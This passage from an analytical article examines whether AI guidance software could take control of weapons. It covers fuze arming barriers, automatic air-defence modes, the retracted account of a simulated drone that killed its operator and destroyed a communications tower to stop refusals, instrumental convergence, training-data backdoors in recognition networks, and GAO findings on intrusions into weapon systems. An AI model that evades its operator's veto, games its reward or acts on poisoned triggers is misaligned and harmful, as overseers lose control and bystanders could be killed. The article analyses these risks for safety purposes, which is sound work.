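A guidance computer already measures acceleration, so designers could save money by having it signal the fuze that the missile has launched. Janow's board discourages this and always prefers separate sensors for guidance and arming. If the two share a sensor, the raw data may pass through the guidance computer only if the computer does not change it. A guidance computer that processes the data becomes safety-critical, and Janow called certifying it expensive and cumbersome.

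In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, Lalbahadur (2018) based an exam question for engineers on a similar design. In the design, the guidance processor confirms that an accelerometer has measured ten times the acceleration of gravity for eight seconds after the launch signal. Lalbahadur told the engineers that this was not a valid arming condition and asked why. One possible answer was that the fuze did not sense the acceleration directly.

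These engineers were worried about faults, but their preferred design also protects against an AI trying to detonate a warhead, because a guidance model can't produce launch acceleration in a missile sitting in a rack. The permitted shortcut offers less protection, because if arming data passes through the guidance computer, faulty or hostile software there might alter it. The fuze would then depend on its other safety features.

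Software has a legitimate role in some fuzes. Janow described ammunition that can burst above an enemy behind a wall. A fire-control system sends the fuze the distance. In the design he preferred, the fuze unlocks when it senses the launch, then arms on command near the burst point. A wrong distance can make the round burst in the wrong place, but only after the fuze has sensed the physical conditions of launch.

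#### What the device does not protect

The safe-and-arm device mostly protects the people who handle and launch the weapon. Janow's board defines a safe separation distance, at which a member of the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin. The device does not check the target. If a guidance model mistakes a milk lorry for the radar lorry, it can steer the armed missile into the milk lorry, and the fuze will set off the warhead as designed.

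*MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition of the standard, excludes hand grenades and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have their own locks and codes. A force that has not adopted the standard can ignore it.

The pilot in the example makes the last human decision by pressing the release button. If the missile then flies 15 kilometres at 300 metres per second, that decision comes 50 seconds before impact.

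### Weapons with fewer barriers

#### A ship's gun in automatic mode

An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves may appear over the horizon less than 90 seconds before it hits. Many warships therefore carry a fast-firing gun to shoot at missiles in the last few kilometres of their approach. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, has its own radars and computer. Since long before modern machine learning, it has had an automatic mode in which it searches for objects, checks whether their speed and course make them a threat, and opens fire without human approval.

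In an automatic gun, the software that aims and the software that decides to fire are parts of one system, so most of the separation between guidance and firing is gone. The usual naval ammunition doesn't add a separate arming step, because the rounds are solid metal with no warhead. The last human decision is to authorise automatic mode, which may happen minutes or hours before the gun fires. Once fired, the rounds reach the target in a second or two. The crew can stop the gun, but only if they notice a mistake in time.

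In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby American frigate locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the battleship but killed nobody. The gun fired under a permission its crew had given before anyone knew there would be chaff in the air, so it did not escape their control in the sense of overriding an order.

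#### An air-defence battery in automatic mode

The American Patriot system can launch interceptors by itself. Its computer classifies objects by their speed, height and path, and in automatic mode it engages those that meet the criteria unless an operator intervenes. An operator's last active decision is the choice of mode, which may come hours before a launch. Operators may then have a few seconds to veto the launch, and the interceptor may fly for some tens of seconds. A guidance model inside the interceptor did not cause Patriot batteries to shoot down allied aircraft in 2003.

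In this case the battery's software has taken over the steps up to the launch command, but the later barriers remain. The interceptor still has a safe-and-arm device that prevents arming before launch, and the interceptor's guidance still does not control whether it launches. AI that could fire a missile is therefore more likely to be found in the battery's computer than in the missile's own.

#### A munition that searches for radars

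The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, passes through the barriers to launch before it has found a target, which reverses the usual order. Its crew chooses an area and launches the drone, which may then search for hours. The crew makes its last decision at launch, without knowing which radar the drone will hit or whether it will hit one at all.

The Harpy's software can't launch the drone, so steering and firing remain separate in a narrow sense. But once the drone is in the air, steering it into a radar is the attack, and the software determines which radar it hits and when. If a friendly unit moves into the area and switches on a similar radar, the safe-and-arm device won't stop the drone from attacking it. The main safeguard is the people who set the area and the flight time, and they have to predict what will be there for the whole flight.

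#### A drone with one computer

A small attack drone can be built without nearly all the barriers. In some possible designs, one computer controls the motors, runs the recognition network and sends the signal that detonates the charge. No aircraft has to release the drone, and the only arming switch may be a setting in the same computer. If the builder also leaves out a separate safe-and-arm device, a single software error could set off the charge on the ground beside the crew. The Fourth Law's laboratory test partly resembled such a design, in that software chose when to drop a bomb.

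When a pilot marks the target, the last human decision comes shortly before impact. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second hits 20 seconds later. When the drone searches for its own target, the last human decision is to launch it, perhaps half an hour before impact.

A rule in the US fuze standard would make this design difficult. According to Janow, any component, including software, counts as part of the fuze if it helps to unlock the safety features and engineers cannot isolate it from them. The recognition network could then fall under the standard, and its makers would have to show that no credible software failure could defeat the safety features. That would be very hard for a network whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. A small, separate safe-and-arm device would restore the barrier and is probably easier.

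However, there is pressure to arm drones quickly. Ostar-Exel and Picinic cite a July 2025 Pentagon memo that directs weapons safety boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. They also list new American guidance for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, and a NATO counterpart due for ratification in September 2026. They name AI among the technologies that affect fuze standards but don't describe a rule for it. A quick review can still be careful, but an engineer is more likely to miss the 30-day deadline when analysing a neural network than when inspecting a mechanical lock.

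These rules matter less in a war where small workshops build drones from commercial parts. A Russian workshop does not have to follow NATO standards, and neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes how many of its drones have a separate safe-and-arm device.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 many news organisations reported that, for the first time, a drone might have hunted people down without orders. The reports concerned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in Libya's civil war, and were based on a few sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

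The panel described the retreat of forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who had besieged Tripoli. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

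This is a weaker claim than the one in the headlines. The word "or" leaves open which drones hit the convoys, and Turkey had also supplied the other side with larger drones that people flew remotely. The passage describes the autonomous weapons' programming but does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. It names no victim, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone had died. Al-Monitor dated the likely use to March 2020, but the panel gave no date for a Kargu-2 attack, and its table of weapons deliveries lists the drone as identified on 27 May.

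The panel was investigating violations of an arms embargo, so its main concern was who had sent the drone to Libya. For its account of the fighting as a whole, it cited confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses, its own analysis and social media commentary, without saying which of these supported the sentence about programming. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but investigators would normally need its software records or testimony from its crew to find out how it selected a target.

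The drone's abilities don't settle the matter either. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 has both manual and autonomous modes. Its maker, STM, had said that the drone used machine learning to select and engage targets (The Independent, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*). After the panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). The company had a commercial reason to claim this ability and a reputational reason to deny it.

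An autonomous attack is therefore possible but unproven. If it happened, people had still programmed the drones and sent them towards an enemy. A Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour, so the last human decision would have come at most about that long before impact. The same table of deliveries lists a Harpy, a much older autonomous weapon, identified in April 2020.

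## Whether a guidance model could take control by itself

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that had turned on its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was a "Thought Experiment"* quotes the account published afterwards by the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. In that account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but the operator had the final say and sometimes refused an attack. Each refusal deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it from attacking.

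None of this happened. The society added a correction on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and didn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

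### How a bad reward could produce the story

In reinforcement learning, the reward covers only what the designers thought to include. If it leaves out something they care about, it is misspecified.

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses four of the attacks. A policy that obeys earns 60 points. A policy that first kills the operator and then attacks every site earns 100. If the trainers deduct 30 points for killing the operator, that policy still earns 70. If they deduct 50, it earns 50, which is less than the policy that obeys, but a policy that destroys the tower instead loses no points and earns 100.

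These totals assume that the drone may fire unless the operator says no. If every launch required the operator's approval, killing the operator would not raise the drone's score. The programmers would also have to make the operator and the tower targets that a missile can hit in the simulation, and the policy would have to hit them by chance before it could learn that doing so raises its score. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when the software could block them.

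A milder version of the problem occurred in a real programme. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the aircraft's AI pilots learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulated runs, but the simulation had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the first live flights. Without it, an AI pilot might have broken the aircraft in a hard turn, but that would not have given the AI control of anything else.

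### The argument in four premises

Hamilton's drone could do several things that real guidance software may be unable to do. For a guidance model to take control by itself, four premises have to be true of it:

1. The model has an aim that more control would serve.
2. It can represent the launcher, the network or its operators.
3. Its outputs reach something beyond the fins.
4. It lasts long enough to act on a plan.

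#### The aim

The case for the first premise rests on instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues describe this as the idea that a strongly goal-directed agent will usually try to gain resources, keep itself running and stop others from interfering, because these things help with almost any goal. If this is right, a drone trained hard to destroy missile sites may seek control without being trained to, because an operator who can call off attacks gets in the way. Uuk and colleagues also review experiments in which AI models that had learned to game simple tasks went on to tamper with their own reward, although this was rare.

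The objection is that a program can be very good at a task without being goal-directed in this sense. A chess program plays to win, but it considers only chess moves, so it can't try to stop someone from unplugging the computer. The experiments also tested general-purpose AI, not guidance models. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation in such systems "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

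#### The representation

A model represents an operator if something inside it stands for the operator and affects its output. Neural networks learn features that nobody labelled, so a recognition network trained on battlefield footage could develop a feature for launch vehicles, or for the people who stand next to them. A language model is more likely to have such features, because its training text describes missiles, radios and officers.

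A guidance model's feature for "lorry with tubes on the back" doesn't include that this lorry fired the weapon, or that somebody inside it can cancel the attack. The model would have to get those facts from its training or its inputs, and most guidance models receive only images or measurements of motion.

Uuk and colleagues judge situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to be "weakly implausible" even in general-purpose models. They warn that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure situational awareness, and they covered only systems released up to mid-2025.

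#### The outputs

A designer can make the third premise true by adding a connection, as in the laboratory test where software chose when a drone dropped its bomb. It could also become true by accident, because a recognition network passes its results to other programs, which may have flaws. Hackers sometimes take over a program by sending it malformed data, and a network's output might have the same effect.

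A hacker finds flaws in a program by studying it, trying many inputs and watching what happens. A recognition network outputs a fixed-length list of numbers and usually gets no feedback on what the next program does with them, so training can't reward it for finding a flaw in that program. If its output did trigger a flaw, a crash would be much more likely than a takeover.

#### The time

Many guided weapons fly for only a few minutes, and the model is destroyed along with the weapon. But a loitering munition can stay in the air for hours, and an aircraft can land and fly again. An armed force may also install the same model in thousands of drones. All the copies would share any bad tendency, and each could act on it without remembering anything. A shared tendency is still much less than a shared plan, because copies that can't communicate can't divide up work or build on each other's work.

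### Frozen weights

Whether a model could act on a plan over several flights depends partly on whether it still learns. Training changes a model's weights, but engineers normally freeze them before installing the model, and nothing that happens in flight can change them after that. If a drone with a frozen model loses track of a tank behind smoke, the next drone with the same model will be no better at tracking a tank through smoke.

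A model that keeps learning in use is harder to vouch for, because its weights drift from the version that engineers tested and a misspecified reward can keep shaping it in the field. If an operator's refusals lowered its score, it could in principle learn over many flights to behave in ways that avoided refusals, which a frozen model can't learn to do in the field.

Freezing a model's weights does not remove a bad tendency that the model learned in training. A frozen model can also hold information for a while. A language model, for example, responds to all the text in its current input. If its designers let it save notes and read them on the next flight, it could carry a plan from flight to flight without any change to its weights.

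According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers adapt the X-62A's AI pilots and load them from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after takeoff. People therefore decide which version flies.

### The premises applied to four kinds of software

#### Image matchers and recognition networks

Every premise of the argument that a guidance model could take control by itself is false for a fixed image matcher. It has no goal, represents only its stored scene and outputs only a corrected position. It may run for hours in a cruise missile, but it has no plan to carry out in that time.

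A recognition network comes slightly closer, because it may represent a launcher, in the limited sense that it can label one in a picture. Its labels can also influence an operator who sees them on a screen. But its training rewarded it only for labelling each picture correctly, not for anything a label later caused. In the usual design, it also keeps no information from one picture to the next, so it can't store a plan.

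#### Pilots trained by reinforcement learning

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams fought in simulated F-16s. The winner, built by the company Heron Systems, beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight fights (Undark, *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of the runner-up, which also beat a human expert five times out of five.

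This AI pilot received the position, motion and condition of both aircraft fifty times a second. It controlled the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. It had no trigger, because the simulation counted damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the AI's aircraft. Three policies with different fighting styles flew the aircraft, and a fourth, the selector, chose between them ten times a second.

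This pilot comes closer to having an aim than the image matcher or the recognition network. Its designers rewarded it for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it, and penalised it for letting the opponent do the same. But the aim was very short-term. Training discounted rewards by 1 percent per step, so for the flying policies a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Rewards faded more slowly for the selector, but one a minute away still counted for only about a quarter of 1 percent. Training therefore gave almost no reward for preparing for anything more distant, and no fight lasted longer than 300 seconds.

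The second and third premises are false in the simulation, because the inputs included no operator, launcher or network, and the outputs only moved the aircraft.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in 2023 AI pilots in the X-62A fought crewed F-16s, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI with an independent switch, but never had to during the dogfights. If the AI's outputs can't affect that switch, the AI can't stop the crew from taking over. Without such a switch, an AI with access only to the flight controls could fly a fighter into a control tower, so a model that doesn't meet the third premise can still be dangerous.

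AI pilots are also gaining access to more sensors and controls. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents using a real infrared sensor flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that automates its flight controls and sensors. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the jet's core software is unchanged.

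A planned upgrade will give the X-62A modern network data communications, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Whether this helps satisfy the second and third premises depends on whether engineers connect the AI to the network and what the AI can send over it.

Engineers are also working on limits that an AI pilot can't override. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software on the X-62A that corrects commands before they would take the aircraft past set safety limits. The software passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The pilot was human, so these flights don't show how the software handles an AI's mistakes. Still, a test pilot trying to break a limit is a fairly demanding test. The limits apply only to flying and don't cover the choice of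 target.

#### Size, and language models on drones

Guidance models are much smaller than large language models, and some people dismiss the argument for that reason. The smallest versions in *SDD-YOLO* (2026), a study of networks that spot small drones from the ground, have about 2.5 million parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, a network with 3 million parameters takes about 3 megabytes, the size of a phone photograph. A language model with a trillion parameters takes about 1 terabyte, more than 300,000 times as much. The number of bytes per parameter varies, but *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) confirms that the stored size of such recognition networks closely follows the parameter count.

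The Jetson Orin NX, a computer that researchers often put on drones, weighs about 180 grams with its carrier board and has 16 gigabytes of memory. Holding the trillion-parameter model in memory would take more than 60 of them. A missile with this kind of computer therefore can't run a model that large, and the model could not copy itself into the missile.

Smaller language models do fit on a drone's computer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes models of 2 billion parameters as small enough to run on board, and reports that one this size fits in the Orin NX's memory. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model of 8 billion parameters also fits but takes more than 3.3 seconds per answer. A drone moving at 25 metres per second would fly more than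 80 metres in that time.

A model's size is also a poor measure of its skill. Each flying policy in the runner-up's dogfighting AI had a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. If each policy received about 50 numbers as input, it had only around 700,000 weights, fewer than a small recognition network. Size rules out the largest models, but it does not show whether a smaller one could take control.

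The second premise is partly true of a small language model, which can write a sensible sentence about an operator cancelling an attack, but that knowledge may not affect what it does in flight. The first premise is uncertain. The model's instructions may give it a goal, and its training may have added others, but researchers have looked for such goals mainly in much larger models.

The third premise depends on the builder:

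- Cai and colleagues put a model of half a billion parameters on a drone computer and never let it command the vehicle. It only tells the navigation software whether a type of object moves and how much room to leave around it.
- Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested small models for choosing between actions such as continuing a mission, returning to base and asking for help. A separate flight controller would carry out the choice. Only one of the four specialised decision models got as far as answering questions on the drone-sized board they used.
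- In *VLA-AN* (2025), a model on the drone's own computer takes in camera images and spoken-style instructions and produces the actions that steer the aircraft.

These experiments concerned navigation and mission choices, and none of the models had an output that fired a weapon.

| Software | Has an aim that control would serve | Represents launcher, network or operators | Outputs reach beyond steering | Lasts long enough for a plan |
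|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image matcher | No | No | No | Flies for hours, but has no plan |
| Recognition network | No | Barely: it may label a launcher in a picture | Only through the people or programs that use its labels | No: it normally starts afresh with each picture |
| Pilot trained by reinforcement learning | Partly: a high score in the next few seconds | No, in the 2020 simulation | No in 2020; sensors on newer test aircraft | One fight or flight, unless it can store information |
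| Small language model on a drone | Uncertain | Partly, from its training text | If the builder connects it | One flight, or longer if it can save notes |

As built, none of the four meets all the premises. The small language model could come closest, but its builder would have to give it a goal, information about its operators, an output that reaches other equipment and probably a place to save notes. A safety reviewer can look for each of these design choices. A larger model at a command post may already have all of them, so agents that direct drones from there need a separate assessment.

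### Failures that are not takeovers

When a guidance model fails, it can look like disobedience from the ground. Suppose a drone turns away from a tank and dives at an ambulance. If its model has mislabelled the ambulance, an abort command will still work as long as the drone has a link and accepts such commands. To take control, the model would also have to stop the abort command from working. Both cases are equally dangerous for the people in the ambulance, but they require different engineering fixes.

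#### Unfamiliar conditions

A model can fail when conditions differ from its training, for example when a network trained on summer footage is shown snow. A much smaller difference, such as a change of processor, can also affect the result. Pope and colleagues ran identical AI pilots on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team had to round the inputs and outputs during training to make the results match. Michelson and colleagues likewise found that the same model file gave some different answers on a desktop computer and on a board small enough for a drone.

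In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects AI weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until real use. She warns against relying on simulation alone and wants governments to build physical test ranges. She considers generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but prefers strict testing to an outright ban.

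#### Two measurements

Cai and colleagues measured how much harm a model can do without control over the aircraft. In simulation, a drone had to land within half a metre of a target without coming within a metre of a person walking nearby. With ordinary navigation software, the drone succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts. When an unaided language model supplied the safety margins, it succeeded in 3, because the model's wrong or garbled answers disrupted the navigation software. After the researchers gave the model safety notes to consult and restricted the format of its answers, the drone succeeded in 48. In the two other simulated landscapes, the unaided model also did worse than no model.

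*Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) reports an earlier trial of drones that took orders in ordinary language. The best combination of models completed 40 percent of its simulated missions. The failures came partly from invalid commands and partly from objects that the vision model missed or wrongly reported.

Neither trial involved a weapon or a military target, so the percentages don't apply to a missile's recognition network. Armed forces rarely publish error rates for such networks. The landing trial does suggest that removing a model's control outputs isn't enough to make it safe if other software relies on its answers.

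#### Decoys and tampering

A decoy exploits a guidance model that is working as designed. If an inflatable tank matches the pattern the model learned, the missile will fly to it. This gives the enemy some influence over where the missile goes, without giving the model any more control.

Tampering during training can be harder to detect. For example, someone could add a few hundred pictures of civilian lorries with a yellow stripe to the training data and label them as rocket launchers. The finished network may pass every test, because the testers' pictures contain no yellow stripes. In the field, it may then mark any lorry with a yellow stripe as a target. Developers who start from publicly available models, as many Ukrainian companies do, also face the risk that someone tampered with the model before they downloaded it.

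In this case the person who altered the data, rather than the model, gains some control over the weapon. Cutting the drone's radio link would not help, because the fault was in the model before anyone loaded it.

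## Whether weapons are cut off from networks

A tampered model can do harm in a drone only after somebody loads it, and other outside software, such as a hacker's program or an AI agent, also needs a way in. Almost every modern guided weapon exchanges data with other equipment at some point, so keeping it off the internet does not isolate it completely. How isolated a weapon is depends on its type and on whether it is in storage, in flight or in a workshop. Some weapons spend most of their time in a crate with nothing plugged into them.

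### Air gaps and weaker kinds of separation

A system has an air gap when no network connection links it to less trusted networks. If the computer that plans routes for cruise missiles has an air gap, no cable or radio link joins it to the office computers next door. Someone has to carry each new map to it, perhaps on a disc, and anything else on the disc comes too.

A classified network carries secret information and admits only people with clearance. It is separate from the public internet, but it may connect thousands of computers at bases around the world, so an intruder on one may be able to reach the others. In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the malicious code had spread through both unclassified and classified systems.

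A one-way transfer device, often called a data diode, lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. The direction determines what the device protects. A ship could send engine readings to shore through an outward device, and nobody on shore could send a command back through it. A secret computer could receive weather reports through an inward device without leaking anything, but a malicious file could still arrive with the reports.

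A missile with an intermittent radio link might receive two short position updates during a ten-minute flight. Such a link gives an intruder little time, but it is not an air gap, because the receiver, while on, must process each signal at least far enough to tell whether it is genuine.

### Why "not on the internet" does not mean "isolated"

For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed officials who ran American weapon programmes. Several thought weapons were more secure than other systems and pointed out that weapons usually had no direct internet connection. GAO answered that there are more ways into a weapon's systems than may be apparent, including its radio and radar receivers. Even an air-gapped system can be infected by malicious software from a USB device or a compact disc.

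Indirect connections are harder to notice. According to GAO, weapons connect to the Pentagon's own networks and sometimes to defence contractors' networks, and supply and personnel systems sometimes share these networks. A weapon with no network connection may still connect to a system, such as an electrical system, that may be connected to the public internet.

GAO compares this with a 2015 experiment in which researchers remotely shut off a Jeep's engine and controlled its brakes. They got in through a component connected to the internet, and from there reached the internal wiring that carried commands to the rest of the car.

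However, a command can travel through a chain of connected machines only if each one accepts what the previous machine sends and passes on something the next will act on. A supply database may record that a ship has twelve missiles left but have no way to fire one. The Jeep researchers had to study the car's software and wiring before they could control anything, and a warship is harder to obtain and take apart. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, the security researcher Olejnik cites a report from the French military academy Saint-Cyr, which found that weapons have few points of access and use unusual technologies. Olejnik thinks intruders can get past air gaps but would struggle to keep reliable access for long enough to prepare and carry out an attack.

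### What connects to five classes of weapon

The table shows usual arrangements. Individual models differ, and armed forces keep many of the details secret.

| Class | Before launch or departure | In flight or in use | In maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | The launcher or aircraft, which supplies power and target data | No link to the launcher; the seeker still receives heat, light or radar echoes, and some models receive satellite navigation | Test equipment; on some models, a device that loads new software |
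| Missile with an in-flight data link | The same, plus the codes that secure the link | Radio or wire messages, such as a new target position; on some models, an order to abort and pictures sent back | The same, plus equipment for testing the link |
| Remotely piloted drone | The control station and the computer that plans the mission | A near-continuous radio or satellite link to the crew; satellite navigation; other networks that receive its video | Technicians' laptops, software updates, downloads of flight records |
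| Ship's combat system | Shore networks in port; new maps, intelligence and software | The ship's own radars and launchers; radio links to other ships and aircraft; satellite communications | Test equipment and contractors' computers, often while the ship is in port |
| Networked air-defence system | Planning computers that supply maps, rules for engagement and data on friendly aircraft | Radars, launchers and command posts at many sites; links to interceptors in flight | Software updates and technical support at every site |

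The fire-and-forget missile is the most isolated of the five once it is in flight. A guidance model inside it has no link through which it could reach other systems. The missile is also the least useful to an intruder, because it can hit only one target and is gone within minutes.

Networked air-defence systems are almost never isolated. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing in realistic conditions, describes American missile defence as seven weapon systems, a set of sensors and a command element that are spread over a wide area and have to work together. Disconnecting them would protect the system from intruders but would also stop it from working. Such a system's computers may also be able to launch interceptors by themselves, as a Patriot battery's can in automatic mode. Among these five classes, the systems whose software is closest to the decision to fire also tend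 to have the most connections.

### Four routes into a weapon

#### Data links

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had captured live video from American Predator drones, which sent it over an unencrypted link. This gave the militants access to the drones but not control, and American officials found no sign that they had ever steered one.

Encryption hides the content of a message, and authentication lets the receiver check who sent it. A drone needs authentication for its commands even if its video can be left unencrypted. But neither helps if an intruder takes over the crew's control station, because the drone can't distinguish the intruder's commands from the crew's. In its summary of 49 cyber assessments from the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* called radio-frequency and other unconventional cyber threats a new and serious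 challenge.

#### Maintenance equipment

Technicians plug test equipment into a stored missile to check that it still works. The same equipment may connect to hundreds of missiles in turn, so it could carry malicious software between missiles that aren't otherwise connected. This route also exists for old weapons, because they get new software too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports a successful software upgrade to a decades-old missile.

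Isolation also makes repairs slower. GAO found that some weapons can receive software fixes only when they return to particular places. Officials on one programme said they were supposed to install a fix within 21 days of its release, although testing it fully could take months. They had good reason to be careful, since a faulty update to a missile could kill someone. But until the fix is installed, the weapon stays in service with a flaw that its owners, and perhaps others, know about.

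#### Mission data

Before a mission, crews load data such as maps, routes, target positions and descriptions of enemy radars. Planners prepare this data on other computers, often from intelligence that arrived over a network. So even if the weapon or its planning computer has an air gap, people deliberately move data across it before every mission.

Mission data can do harm without containing a malicious program. If someone changes one digit of a target's coordinates, the missile will fly to the wrong building even though all its software is working correctly. A crew can catch the error by comparing the loaded coordinates with the written order, unless the order itself was wrong.

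#### Software supply

Many weapons run commercial or open-source software, according to GAO, and inherit any flaws in it. Someone could also add a flaw deliberately before a weapon is delivered. Olejnik quotes a US Defense Science Board report that mentions "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion". Nobody has publicly confirmed these cases.

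Programs that arrive this way can cause damage without a live connection to their makers. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers were apparently not on the internet. Its makers could not count on steering it from outside, so they built its instructions into it, and they must have known the plant's equipment in great detail.

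This route matters more now that language models write some military software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction encourages the use of AI to write code but treats the result as "unverified input". AI-written code must go through the same security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve any change AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. Developers must also record which models and versions they used.

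An air gap can't stop harmful code that a model wrote and engineers installed. To take control of a weapon this way, though, the model would have to write code that passed human review and security tests, and that still worked months or years later on equipment the model might never have seen. An ordinary mistake in AI-written code seems much more likely to reach a weapon than code written deliberately to take control of it. Review should catch some of both, but how many it catches depends on how carefully people read code that is usually fine.

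### What government testers achieved

According to GAO's 2018 report, military test teams that attacked American weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 found flaws that could ruin a mission in nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing.

In one test, a two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several others looked up default passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed them when installing the software.

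The operators often didn't notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made its activity as obvious as it could. In one test the alarm correctly detected the intruders, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. In another, the team restarted the system and the operators didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

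GAO's testers had "control" in the sense that they could operate a system, but GAO gives no example of a team firing a weapon. GAO deliberately left out the weapons' names and kept some examples vague, so readers can't tell how close any team came to firing one.

#### How far the results can be trusted

The tests could overstate how vulnerable the weapons were once in service. The weapons were still in development, so engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials complained that testers received more information than a real attacker would have. One weapon system did keep out remote intruders satisfactorily, but not people who could physically reach it.

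Other features of the tests could make the weapons look more secure than they are. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years. The teams mostly used simple or moderately advanced tools. One team was not allowed to attack a contractor's network that the weapon used, and another could not use classified networks to attack the weapon. In response to the complaint about inside information, the test organisations reasonably argued that a capable enemy would gather such information too.

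GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, and the reasons to believe this are stronger than the objections. The report is good evidence that weapon designers had neglected security. It is much weaker evidence of how many weapons in service an outsider could take over remotely, because in many of the tests the testers started with access that an outsider would first have to gain.

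### What has changed since 2018

Test officials told GAO that before about 2014, many people in the Pentagon did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons, and programme offices tried to avoid assessments. According to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, two Pentagon instructions now require cybersecurity testing during the development of all the department's systems, including prototypes that may later join its networks.

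A rule still has to be written into each weapon's contract. In a March 2021 follow-up report, GAO found that programmes had better access to security experts than before, but that some of the contracts it reviewed left out cybersecurity requirements. The rules also take a long time to affect the weapons in service. GAO warned in 2018 that the new requirements mostly applied to new programmes, which could take many years to deliver anything. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the most expensive programmes were delaying their milestones again.

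DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives survivability results for 12 systems, meaning roughly whether they could keep working under attack. Six were survivable, four were not and two were partly survivable. The office blamed the failures primarily on vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, it had found 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

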